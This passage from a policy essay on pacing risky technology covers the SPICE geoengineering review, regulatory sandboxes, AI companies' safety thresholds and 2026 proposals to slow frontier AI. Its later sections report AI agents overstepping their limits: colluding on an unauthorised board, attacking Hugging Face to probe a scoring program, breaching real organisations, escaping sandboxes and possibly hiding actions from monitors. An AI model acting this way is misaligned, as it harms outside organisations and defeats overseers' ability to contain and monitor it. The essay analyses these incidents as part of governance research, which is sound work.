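The OECD has already applied the framework to neurotechnology. Its *Anticipatory governance of emerging technologies* describes the OECD's toolkit for the field, which lists possible actions under 13 goals.

The framework is a combined approach, but governments can choose how far to follow its advice, and China is not an OECD member. A British research council had already tried a stronger arrangement, in which it could refuse to release the money for an experiment.

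### The SPICE balloon test

In 2010 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the main British funder of engineering research, held a five-day event on geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate to counteract global warming. Researchers, many of whom had never met, devised projects and competed for funding. One result was the £1.6 million Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE) project. Its researchers wanted to know whether spraying reflective particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth, as large volcanic eruptions do.

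They imagined delivering the particles through a pipe 20 kilometres long, held up at the top by a balloon. They planned a test at a twentieth of the size to see how such a structure would move in the wind and whether their computer models could predict that movement. A balloon would lift a hose one kilometre above a field, and a pump would send up 150 litres of water.

The water used in the test was very unlikely to hurt anyone. Critics objected to what the test might lead to, and feared that even studying geoengineering would give politicians an excuse not to cut emissions.

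The funders had invited only two social scientists to the event. One participant told Murphy and colleagues that ethical scrutiny came up "right at the final hurdle, when they realised what they'd funded". The council then added a programme of public discussions and a stage gate, a checkpoint that a project must pass before its next stage can begin. Owen wrote its criteria, and Macnaghten chaired its panel, which also included another sociologist, an atmospheric scientist, an aerospace engineer and an environmental campaigner.

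The panel interviewed the SPICE team on 15 June 2011 and judged the test against five criteria, which Stelzer quotes.

| Criterion | Panel's view |
|---|---|
| The test was safe, and the team had identified and managed the main risks | Met |
| The test complied with the relevant regulations | Met |
| The team would explain the project clearly enough to allow a balanced discussion | More work needed |
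| The team had described future uses and effects, and would review them as it learned more | More work needed |
| The team had ways to find out what the public and interested groups thought of those uses and effects | More work needed |

An ordinary safety review would have covered only the first two criteria and approved the test. The panel's verdict was "pass pending", and people soon disagreed about what that meant. The project's leader, the Bristol scientist Matthew Watson, wrote the next day that the team had passed, pending some further effort. One panel member thought the team would pass only if its further work was good enough. This member said the panel had agreed that failing one criterion meant failing the whole review, which put pressure on it to avoid the word "fail". Another member had expected to review geoengineering and was uncomfortable reviewing a balloon instead.

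In September the universities of Bristol and Cambridge and another research council announced that the test would probably take place within months. The University of Cambridge's *SPICE Project announced at British Science Festival* described the expert panel and the public consultation as part of the project's governance. More than 50 organisations then signed a letter of protest. The funder postponed the test, and the panel never met again. Watson (2011), in *DECC response to HOME as reported by geoengineeringpolitics blog*, insisted that the funder had decided on the postponement before the letter, to give the team more time to consult people.

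### Why the team cancelled the test

The team called off the test in May 2012. Watson (2012), in *Testbed news*, gave three reasons. First, there were no international rules for geoengineering experiments, and he personally thought the test premature, although many of his colleagues disagreed. Second, a patent raised a possible conflict of interest. Third, resolving both problems would take so long that the results would come too late to be much use to the project's computer models.

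The patent application covered equipment for spreading particles from a balloon or airship. Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* names the applicants as Peter Davidson, a consultant, and two Cambridge engineers, Hugh Hunt and Chris Burgoyne. Hunt was a SPICE investigator, and Davidson had been an adviser at the event where the project began, though he said he stayed out of the discussions about it. The three had applied before anyone proposed SPICE, but the rest of the team learned the details only a year into the project. Davidson told the journalist Cressey, in *Canceled*, that the funder knew he might have intellectual property. Another adviser at the event said nobody had told him about the application. Nobody accused the applicants of wrongdoing, and Hunt said any income would go to climate charities.

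Hunt gave Physics World a different reason for the cancellation, saying that the funder had still not approved the next step and that the team had "had enough of waiting".

The review caused much of the delay, because the council withheld permission until the team had done more consultation, but it did not cause the patent dispute or the lack of international rules. None of the five criteria covered who owned the technology, so the panel could have approved the test without learning about the patent. The University of Exeter's *Responsible innovation*, which describes Owen's work, credits responsible innovation with leading the team to drop the test. That is more than the evidence supports, since nobody knows whether the test would have gone ahead without the patent.

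The council stopped the part of SPICE that worried people, but the rest continued. Most of the project had always been laboratory work and computer modelling, and its researchers went on studying which particles might work best, modelling their effects on the climate and examining other ways of delivering them.

The cancellation had a larger effect on other projects. Stelzer thinks it slowed outdoor experiments throughout the field. The next prominent experiment, Harvard's SCoPEx, was meant to release about 100 grams of calcium carbonate from a balloon 20 kilometres up in 2020. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without releasing anything.

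### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial under relaxed rules. A company with a product that doesn't fit the existing rules applies to the regulator, who decides which rules to relax, how many customers may take part and for how long. The company reports what happens. The regulator can then let the company expand, change the rules for everyone or end the trial.

Britain's financial regulator created the first regulatory sandbox in 2015, and more than 50 countries have followed, according to the working paper *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*. The published version (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) uses differences in when British companies entered the sandbox, and finds that they raised 15 per cent more capital after entering and that their probability of raising any rose by half. The companies were also more likely to survive and took out more patents.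 An earlier version, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, suggests that investors learned more about the companies and worried less about what regulators would do.

These results are good evidence that sandboxes help new companies, but they don't measure whether customers were safer, and a sandbox could attract investment and still let a bad product through.

Sandboxes suit technologies whose harm grows with the number of users. If a payment app fails in a trial with 500 customers, only those customers can lose money. Limiting the number of users does little to contain an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory, or an AI model that thieves copy. In such cases, the regulator would have to be confident about containment before the trial began, even though testing containment is part of the trial's purpose.

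### Objections and replies

The council could stop the SPICE test because it was funding the work. "It's their money so we can't spend it", Hunt said. A private investor might have let the team go ahead. Watson complained that people who cared about governance faced heavy scrutiny while others, such as the Russian scientist Yuri Izrael, had already run field trials without any. Like a voluntary pause, this kind of review can therefore hold back the most cooperative researchers while leaving the rest unaffected.

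It is also slow. Eleven months passed between the panel's meeting and the cancellation, and the panel never reached a final decision.

Public review can also make a project look legitimate after its supporters have decided to go ahead. The universities cited the SPICE review when announcing the test, and the council later cited responsible innovation when explaining why the test would not happen. If people can use the same process to justify either decision, it may have little influence on which one they make.

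Stelzer has deeper doubts about public participation. Powerful participants may define the problem to suit themselves, discussion may not resolve disagreements that come from different values, and a majority can be wrong. He would rather have experts examine each technology's ethical problems, including whether people could contain it, test it on a small scale and reverse its effects. Spraying particles into the stratosphere, for example, would be hard to reverse because temperatures could jump if the spraying suddenly stopped. But he acknowledges that his method is less democratic, since experts would have to guess the interests of people they had not consulted and might favour their own preferences.

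Defenders of responsible innovation blame many of SPICE's troubles on the late start of its review. In a 2011 article in *Nature*, Macnaghten and Owen wrote that the rules should have been in place before anyone conceived the project, and that nobody should have announced a date for the experiment until the team had met the criteria. Watson mostly agreed, although the review was delaying his own experiment. He compared governance to a safety barrier at the edge of a cliff, and found the panel exhausting but fair.

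Supporters of public review can also defend reviewing a harmless test. In *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation*, Stilgoe points out that the researchers themselves had called their test the first field test of a geoengineering technology in the UK. People were reacting to the technology, and a panel that considered only the water to be sprayed would have missed the reason for the controversy.

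The worry about false legitimacy is harder to answer. Owen and his colleagues share it, and have warned that the European Union's version of responsible innovation could become a new name for business as usual. They ask policymakers to be clear about their motives, but a review that projects could really fail would be more convincing. Owen and Macnaghten are also not neutral judges of SPICE, because they designed and ran its review. Murphy and colleagues provide a useful outside view, though they interviewed only five participants.

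### Private and fast-moving research

A research council cannot withhold money from a company that funds its own research, so reviewers would need control over something else the company needs. A government could require a licence for dangerous experiments, or make access to specialised equipment or customers depend on passing a review. Regulatory sandboxes offer a reward, since admission helps companies raise money. That may persuade a start-up to cooperate, but a frontier AI developer that already has billions of dollars has less reason to do so.

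Reviewers would also have to choose where to put the gates. For the SPICE project, the obvious place was before work moved from the laboratory to the open air. Software developers may change a product every day, so a law would have to name particular steps, such as starting a very large training run, letting a model act without supervision inside the company, or releasing it. Some AI companies have set their own safety thresholds, but they are free to change them, so outsiders cannot hold the companies to them.

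A company may release several models in the eleven months that SPICE spent waiting. A faster review would need a permanent panel, criteria that the company knew in advance, and a deadline for each decision. The law would also have to specify what happens if the panel misses a deadline. Automatic approval could reward a company for withholding information until time ran out, while automatic refusal could let an understaffed panel block useful research without giving a reason. Automatic refusal is the safer rule for experiments that could cause a catastrophe, provided the government pays for enough reviewers.

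The panel could not hold every discussion in public, because it would need to see trade secrets and details that could help an attacker. It could still publish its criteria, its decisions and its members' financial interests. It should also ask who owns the technology and who would profit from it, questions the SPICE panel's criteria left out. Public consultation would have to begin earlier, with questions about kinds of research rather than individual products, because a few weeks before a release is too late to ask people whether they want the technology at all.

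## Slowing development without stopping it

AI companies' safety thresholds resemble the stage gate in the SPICE project, except that each company writes the criteria and judges the results itself. A company continues development until a stated danger sign appears, then must stop unless it has the right protection ready. Pacing is stricter because it limits the speed of development even when no danger sign has appeared.

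### Conditional commitments

A conditional commitment is a promise to stop, slow down or add safeguards if a stated danger sign appears. A company might make one if it fears that its models could help someone make a biological weapon.

1. The threshold is the ability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving substantial help to someone with only basic training in biology.
2. The test shows whether the model has that ability. The company might ask two groups of novices to plan a harmless but similar experiment, let only one group use the model, and compare the plans.
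3. The safeguard is what the company must have in place once a model reaches the threshold. It might need filters that block dangerous answers and enough security to stop thieves from copying the model.
4. The halt applies if the safeguard is missing. The company holds the model back, or stops training more capable ones, until the safeguard is ready.

People who disagree about the danger can accept the same commitment. Someone who thinks AI will never help terrorists expects the threshold to stay out of reach, so the promise seems harmless to them, while someone who expects trouble next year gets protection by then. The commitment also eases the Collingridge dilemma, because the company waits for evidence but decides how it will respond before customers and investors demand the product.

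Each part can fail, though. A vague threshold lets a company argue that its model has not reached it. A test can miss an ability, especially if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Safeguards may take longer to build than the ability they guard against, and whoever made the promise can later change it.

### How companies weakened their promises

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. The company ranked models by danger, much as biologists rank laboratories by the germs they handle, and promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not meet the safety requirements for them. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, under which it would release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and would stop developing a model whose risk remained "critical".

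Both companies later made their promises depend on what their competitors did. Anthropic added the clause that Mengesha describes, which lets it lower some safeguards if another developer has passed a danger threshold without them. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that this did not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

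In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the unconditional pledge to pause. Semafor reported that the company had eased its restrictions to avoid slowing down. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company would instead publish safety roadmaps and risk reports.

Anthropic defends this position by arguing that a pause by one laboratory would achieve little. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the essay of the same name, quotes the company as saying, "It would change who the front-runner is." This is reasonable if a rival is close behind and less careful. But outsiders could hold Anthropic to its 2023 promise without knowing anything about its rivals. Now the company has to judge the size of its own lead. A rule that applies only to a clear leader also binds neither Anthropic nor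 OpenAI if the two are roughly level.

### A model of speed limits

A regulator could impose a limit instead of relying on promises. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) examines what kind of limit would work best when neither the regulator nor the developer knows how dangerous a technology is.

In the model, the technology is either good or bad. In each period, a developer decides how far to scale it up. The scale can rise or stay the same but never fall, because people cannot undo what they have built or released. Scaling up further increases society's gains if the technology is good and its losses if it is bad.

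People learn whether a technology is safe both by using it and by waiting. With a new drug, for example, treating more patients reveals rare side effects, and following them for longer reveals delayed ones. Some effects appear only after many people have taken the drug for years, so neither way of learning can fully replace the other. Wider use can cause irreversible harm, but waiting delays the benefits.

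The developer's interests differ from society's. If society gains or loses an amount *v*, the developer gets *g*(*v*), where *g* rises at least as steeply for gains as for losses. For example, a company might keep all the profit but bear only a third of the damage. The developer may also know more about the technology than the regulator.

The regulator could tax the developer, set a permanent ceiling, or use what Koh and Sanguanmoo call an adaptive speed limit, which caps the level of development in each period and changes as evidence comes in. The developer pays nothing at or below the limit and faces a prohibitive penalty above it. The regulator sets the limit at the level it would choose if it were running the project itself with the information it has.

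Their first theorem is that no rule has a better worst case than this speed limit when the regulator does not know the developer's motives or private information. If the developer has no extra information, the speed limit works as well as the regulator running the project itself, which is the best the regulator could do. If the developer knows more, it may choose to go slower than the limit. The developer cares less about harm than society does, so any evidence that makes it hold back would also persuade society to hold back.

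The second theorem is that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that offers the best guarantee. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where another rule would do at least as well in every remaining case and better in some. A regulator could get the same guarantee by adding certain payments and charges to the limit, but would later have reason to change them.

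The companies' early promises were not time-consistent. A pledge to halt at a threshold looked sensible in 2023, but by 2026 Anthropic no longer wanted to keep it. The theorems don't solve that problem for companies, because the model has only one developer, no foreign governments, and a regulator that can enforce its limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

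They also think the 2023 call for a pause was, in hindsight, premature, because further scaling had taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### When waiting is worth it

A simple example shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a technology is worth 10 if it is safe and −30 if it is not, and the chance that it is safe is 80 per cent. Developing it now is worth

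0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2,

which is better than never developing it, worth 0. A benefit that arrives one period later counts for only 0.9 of its value.

If waiting one period reveals whether the technology is safe, people can develop it if it is and abandon it if it is not. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10, or 7.2. If waiting reveals nothing, they face the same gamble a period later, worth 0.9 × 2, or 1.8, which is less than the 2 from going ahead at once.

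People might instead develop the technology to a tenth of its full scale now, gaining 1 or losing 3, and decide about the rest in the next period.

| Choice | Value |
|---|---|
| Never develop | 0 |
| Develop fully now | 2 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 1.8 |
| Wait, and learn the truth | 7.2 |
| Develop a tenth now, learn nothing, then develop the rest | 1.8 |
| Develop a tenth now, learn the truth, then develop the rest only if safe | 6.7 |

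A small first step is nearly as good as waiting if it reveals the danger, and far better if waiting alone would reveal nothing. It does not help if the danger appears only at full scale.

Waiting can be worthwhile even if the information it provides is imperfect. Suppose it allows a test that never raises a false alarm but detects a dangerous technology only with probability *q*. Waiting is then worth 1.8 + 5.4*q* to society, which exceeds the value of going ahead, 2, if the test catches more than about 4 per cent of dangers. For a developer that bears only a third of the harm, going ahead is worth 6 and waiting is worth 5.4 + 1.8*q*, so it prefers to wait only if the test catches more than a third of dangers. Between those two detection rates, society benefits from a delay that the developer would not choose.

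Irreversibility also matters. If people could withdraw a dangerous technology after losing only 3 instead of 30, developing it now would be worth 7.4, slightly more than waiting to learn whether the technology is dangerous.

Pacing therefore helps only if people learn something in the extra time or use it to make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for the second possibility in an extension where a bad technology can become good while society waits. If a period of safety research made half of the dangerous technologies safe, waiting would be worth 5.4 in this example, even if nobody learned which half.

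### The company pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026 the two leading AI companies stopped some of their own work. The first cause was a cybersecurity test in July that involved about 1,200 OpenAI agents. OpenAI thought it had isolated the agents from each other, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly meant to find out how the scoring program worked.

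Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured cybersecurity tests, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

OpenAI described its summer pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Most of these pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success.

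| Company | Trigger | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face attack | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face attack | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Security incidents over the summer | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
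| OpenAI | An agent's unauthorised internet access on 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days, until 1 October |

The September incident is the best documented. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), a Brazilian news article, reports that a model in training was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. The model exploited weak filtering of internet address lookups to question an outside chatbot, which did not identify the person and asked for more information.

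OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half more hours because an automatic stop failed and staff were confused about what was happening. A conditional commitment needs both a test that detects danger and a reliable way to stop.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, with code and hints from its staff. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it had found no easy escape route that would also hide the agents' activity from its monitors. It repaired the flaws, tightened network restrictions and improved its systems for monitoring and shutting down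 agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the tests also uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on.

This was informative waiting, in the terms of the worked example. In 11 days, OpenAI learned about dangers that it might otherwise have discovered during another incident. But the repairs mostly made it harder for agents to get out, and did little to change what they would try to do. OpenAI also decided for itself that its protections were good enough, while admitting that future models might find other gaps. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had reported weaknesses from an earlier review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but they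 had not verified this.

The pauses show that a company can stop valuable work quickly without a law or an agreement with its rivals. They are weaker evidence for conditional commitments, because the companies acted after something had gone wrong. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

### The employees' letter

In July 2026, employees of every American frontier AI company signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier, which asked the government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A copy of the signatory list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 names on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous. The total later passed 1,300, according to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, an analysis from the Institute for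 Progress, a think tank. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the letter.

The letter is mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems helps build a better one. If this speeds up development, people have less time to study each model before the next one arrives.

Fist and Khan find three claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that governments should create the option of slowing it down. As with MIRI's Off Switch, a government can accept the last claim while doubting the first. Fist and Khan therefore recommend preparations that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

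### Amodei's plan

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown agents sacrificing themselves for their group's success and attacking targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

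He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because developers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of that period could barely act on their own, and he compared studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can learn from them. He believes that even one or two extra years of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. This argument from informative waiting implies that a delay becomes more useful as models become more dangerous.

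The plan has three steps.

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators ongoing access close to an employee's. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law would otherwise prevent it.
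3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The order of the steps matters because nobody will trust another company's promise to slow down unless someone inside that company can check it. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* lists four levels for the third step, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

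At the end of November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. The outline would let governments block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, if the model posed an unacceptable risk.

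Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future ones. This would give people time to examine each model before it influenced the next. An agency could lengthen the waiting period. An embedded evaluator could check compliance by comparing the date a model was completed with records of how researchers used it.

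Anthropic has run two smaller experiments: a 14-day waiting period and a six-week delay to a training run. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the full waiting period of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the complete automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day period would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week delay to a single training run would gain only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. All these estimates are very uncertain.

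Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are too large to give up, and that developers can make AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This commitment is also conditional, but it has no stated threshold or test, so nobody outside the company could tell when it applied.

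### Embedded evaluators in practice

Within hours of Amodei's first essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman called evaluators with "employee-like access" a great idea and said, "we will do the same" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). The promise has proved difficult to carry out.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had begun work in its offices. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the employees have company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, confidential legal material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. METR can complain publicly about the redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed.

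Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with colleagues. Anthropic withholds details of model design because METR also works for other companies, but says it will generally try to share them when they really matter. The six evaluators must keep their work secret even from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects.

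This is close to what Amodei promised, though only for METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has a narrower task and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. With an intermediate level of access, evaluators could publish without approval but would see less than METR does. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could say, because they feared leaking trade secrets.

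OpenAI's arrangements fall further short. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as promising "deep access", including source code, training data, models at different stages of training and discussions with researchers. That week, California sued OpenAI over 80 incidents that, according to the state's attorney general, showed a "loss of control".

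In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, compares the terms with Altman's pledge. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether its training encourages models to work secretly against their developers, and whether the safeguards would detect this. Transluce has only six weeks for its first assessment and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR will examine one very large run of reinforcement learning, although it had asked for a broader survey. The assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal chat and can talk only to certain employees.

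None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, the first task Amodei's plan gave evaluators. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Three safety researchers it had recently dismissed, all closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, called the terms a retreat that would make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wanted. Mowshowitz still considers the assessments worthwhile and the assessors well chosen.

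In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory even with full access, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams, rotating staff and procedures refined over decades. Krell's company sells security services, so he has an interest in more auditing, but his contrast with banks is fair. METR can also publish an alarming report but cannot make Anthropic act on it, whereas bank examiners work for a government that can punish the bank.

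### Objections from supporters of a halt

Lifland, whose AI Futures Project also produced *AI 2040: Plan A*, welcomes waiting periods and evaluators but thinks Amodei's plan is far too small. He expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, not one or two. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so an American slowdown alone would end too soon. He would pause AI research and development immediately to gain time and show China that the United States was serious. He would then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

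ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind. A 60- to 90-day waiting period would use up a good part of that lead and, on Lifland's figures, delay fully automated AI research by only about two months. That delay would help modestly if alignment needs another year or two, as Amodei thinks, but slowing development in one country would barely matter if alignment needs a decade.

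Amodei can reply that export controls and better security would lengthen the lead, and that time with today's models is worth more than the same amount of time in 2023. He also supports an international agreement, although Lifland notes that Amodei says little about one in his second essay.

Amodei and Lifland also disagree about what to limit. Amodei would stop a company from training or using a model that crossed a danger threshold without matching improvements in safety. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A cap is cruder, but it does not require anyone to judge whether a model is safe, which nobody can yet do reliably.

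In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. If he would, his only objection to a pause is feasibility. Otherwise, he needs a better argument that developers can build AI safely, which Mowshowitz thinks he asserts without explaining. Mowshowitz also doubts that compulsory risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to evade them. Anthropic already writes one safety document to satisfy California's law and a separate one that it works from.

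This stems from a dispute about Anthropic's strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". He believes a leading company can raise standards by example. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz agrees this can work, but objects that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence. Amodei admits being ahead speeds up the field.

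### Objections from Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected the first essay within days. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins". China's state-run Global Times described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge.

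The Chinese complaint has some basis. Amodei wants to slow American development while restricting China's access to chips, preventing model theft and stopping Chinese developers from learning from the outputs of American models. The New Indian Express points out that this amounts to asking America to slow down and widen its lead at the same time.

The newspaper compares the plan with a model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the gap between the countries, how much the winner gains, how bad losing control would be, and how likely the prize is to exist. Both countries may pause willingly, both may race, or each may want to pause but fear that the other will cheat. In the fourth case, which Amodei fears, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. In the model, this case ends when the follower comes to see a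 catastrophe as worse, but cutting its supply of chips does not end it. If that is right, sharing evidence about accidents with Beijing could do more to slow development than export controls. Amodei could answer that controls protect the United States until China changes its view.

A limit on recursive self-improvement would also be hard to verify. Amodei cites as a model the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but counting chips does not reveal what they are used for. In 1963 governments banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where they were harder to detect. Embedded evaluators could measure the pace of research inside American companies, but neither government is likely to let the other's evaluators into its laboratories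 soon.

### Self-interest and competition law

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his first essay, and The New Indian Express reports that investors expected a valuation of more than $2 trillion. A warning that the company's products might be powerful enough to take over the internet could also advertise them. Rules that require audits and permanent evaluators may be cheap for the largest companies but ruinous for small ones. Trump asked when business leaders had ever requested rules that would bankrupt them. The answer lies in the economist George Stigler's argument that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit.

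Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety, but outsiders cannot easily check this. A better reply is that a company's motives matter less than which companies a rule would restrict. A waiting period that applies only to models significantly more capable than earlier ones mostly restricts the leading companies and gives the others a chance to catch up. A general licensing requirement would instead help the leaders stay ahead. The employees' letter is also harder to dismiss as marketing because its signatories came from competing companies, though many of them presumably own shares in their employers.

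The support from other companies may not mean much. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Altman endorsed pacing and evaluators but not the whole plan, while Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Musk's company xAI had raised $20 billion to expand its computing capacity and develop AI faster.

Agreements between companies to slow development may also conflict with competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree on how much to produce because customers then pay more for less. A court could view an agreement among AI companies to delay better models in much the same way, whatever the reason for it. Ramos raised this issue about Hassabis's proposal too. Amodei acknowledges it and would ask the government for an exemption so that companies could agree to limit the rate of progress.

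An antitrust exemption would have to be narrow, because companies might use meetings about safety to discuss prices or set a pace that suited the slowest of them. A government could avoid this by setting the limit itself, since companies that obey a law do not need to agree with one another. Amodei's November proposals lean towards legislation, but legislation is slow. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes him as saying that companies should meanwhile set standards together voluntarily. Without an exemption, they can safely agree on how to test a model or report an accident, but each would have to decide alone how fast to develop AI.

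## What earlier technologies show about combining the parts

Limits on the pace of AI development are too new to have much of a track record. Governments have been making agreements about other dangers for far longer, and researchers have tested whether some of those agreements worked.

### What studies of treaties found

More than 250,000 international treaties exist, but until 2022 nobody had brought together the research on whether treaties achieve their aims. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, searched 24,096 records for quantitative studies of treaties between three or more countries. They found 224 studies, of which 82, covering 53 treaties, reported their results in enough detail to combine.

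The studies measured very different things, from trade flows to child labour. To compare them, the team converted each result into a *z*-statistic:

*z* = estimated effect ÷ standard error.

The standard error measures how much an estimate is likely to vary by chance. If a treaty seems to have cut pollution by 10 per cent, with a standard error of 4 points, *z* is 2.5 and chance is an unlikely explanation. With a standard error of 10 points, *z* is 1 and the same reduction could easily be due to chance.

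In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their drafters intended. They found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security, and some may have done harm. The Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments signed it for diplomatic credit, knowing they would face few consequences for ignoring it.

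Outside trade and finance, the team compared four ways of holding governments to their word: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, went with better results. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without it, Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

The finding on oversight fits the earlier calculation about breaking a ban, in which detection was useless without a penalty, even though it seems to count against relying on inspectors.

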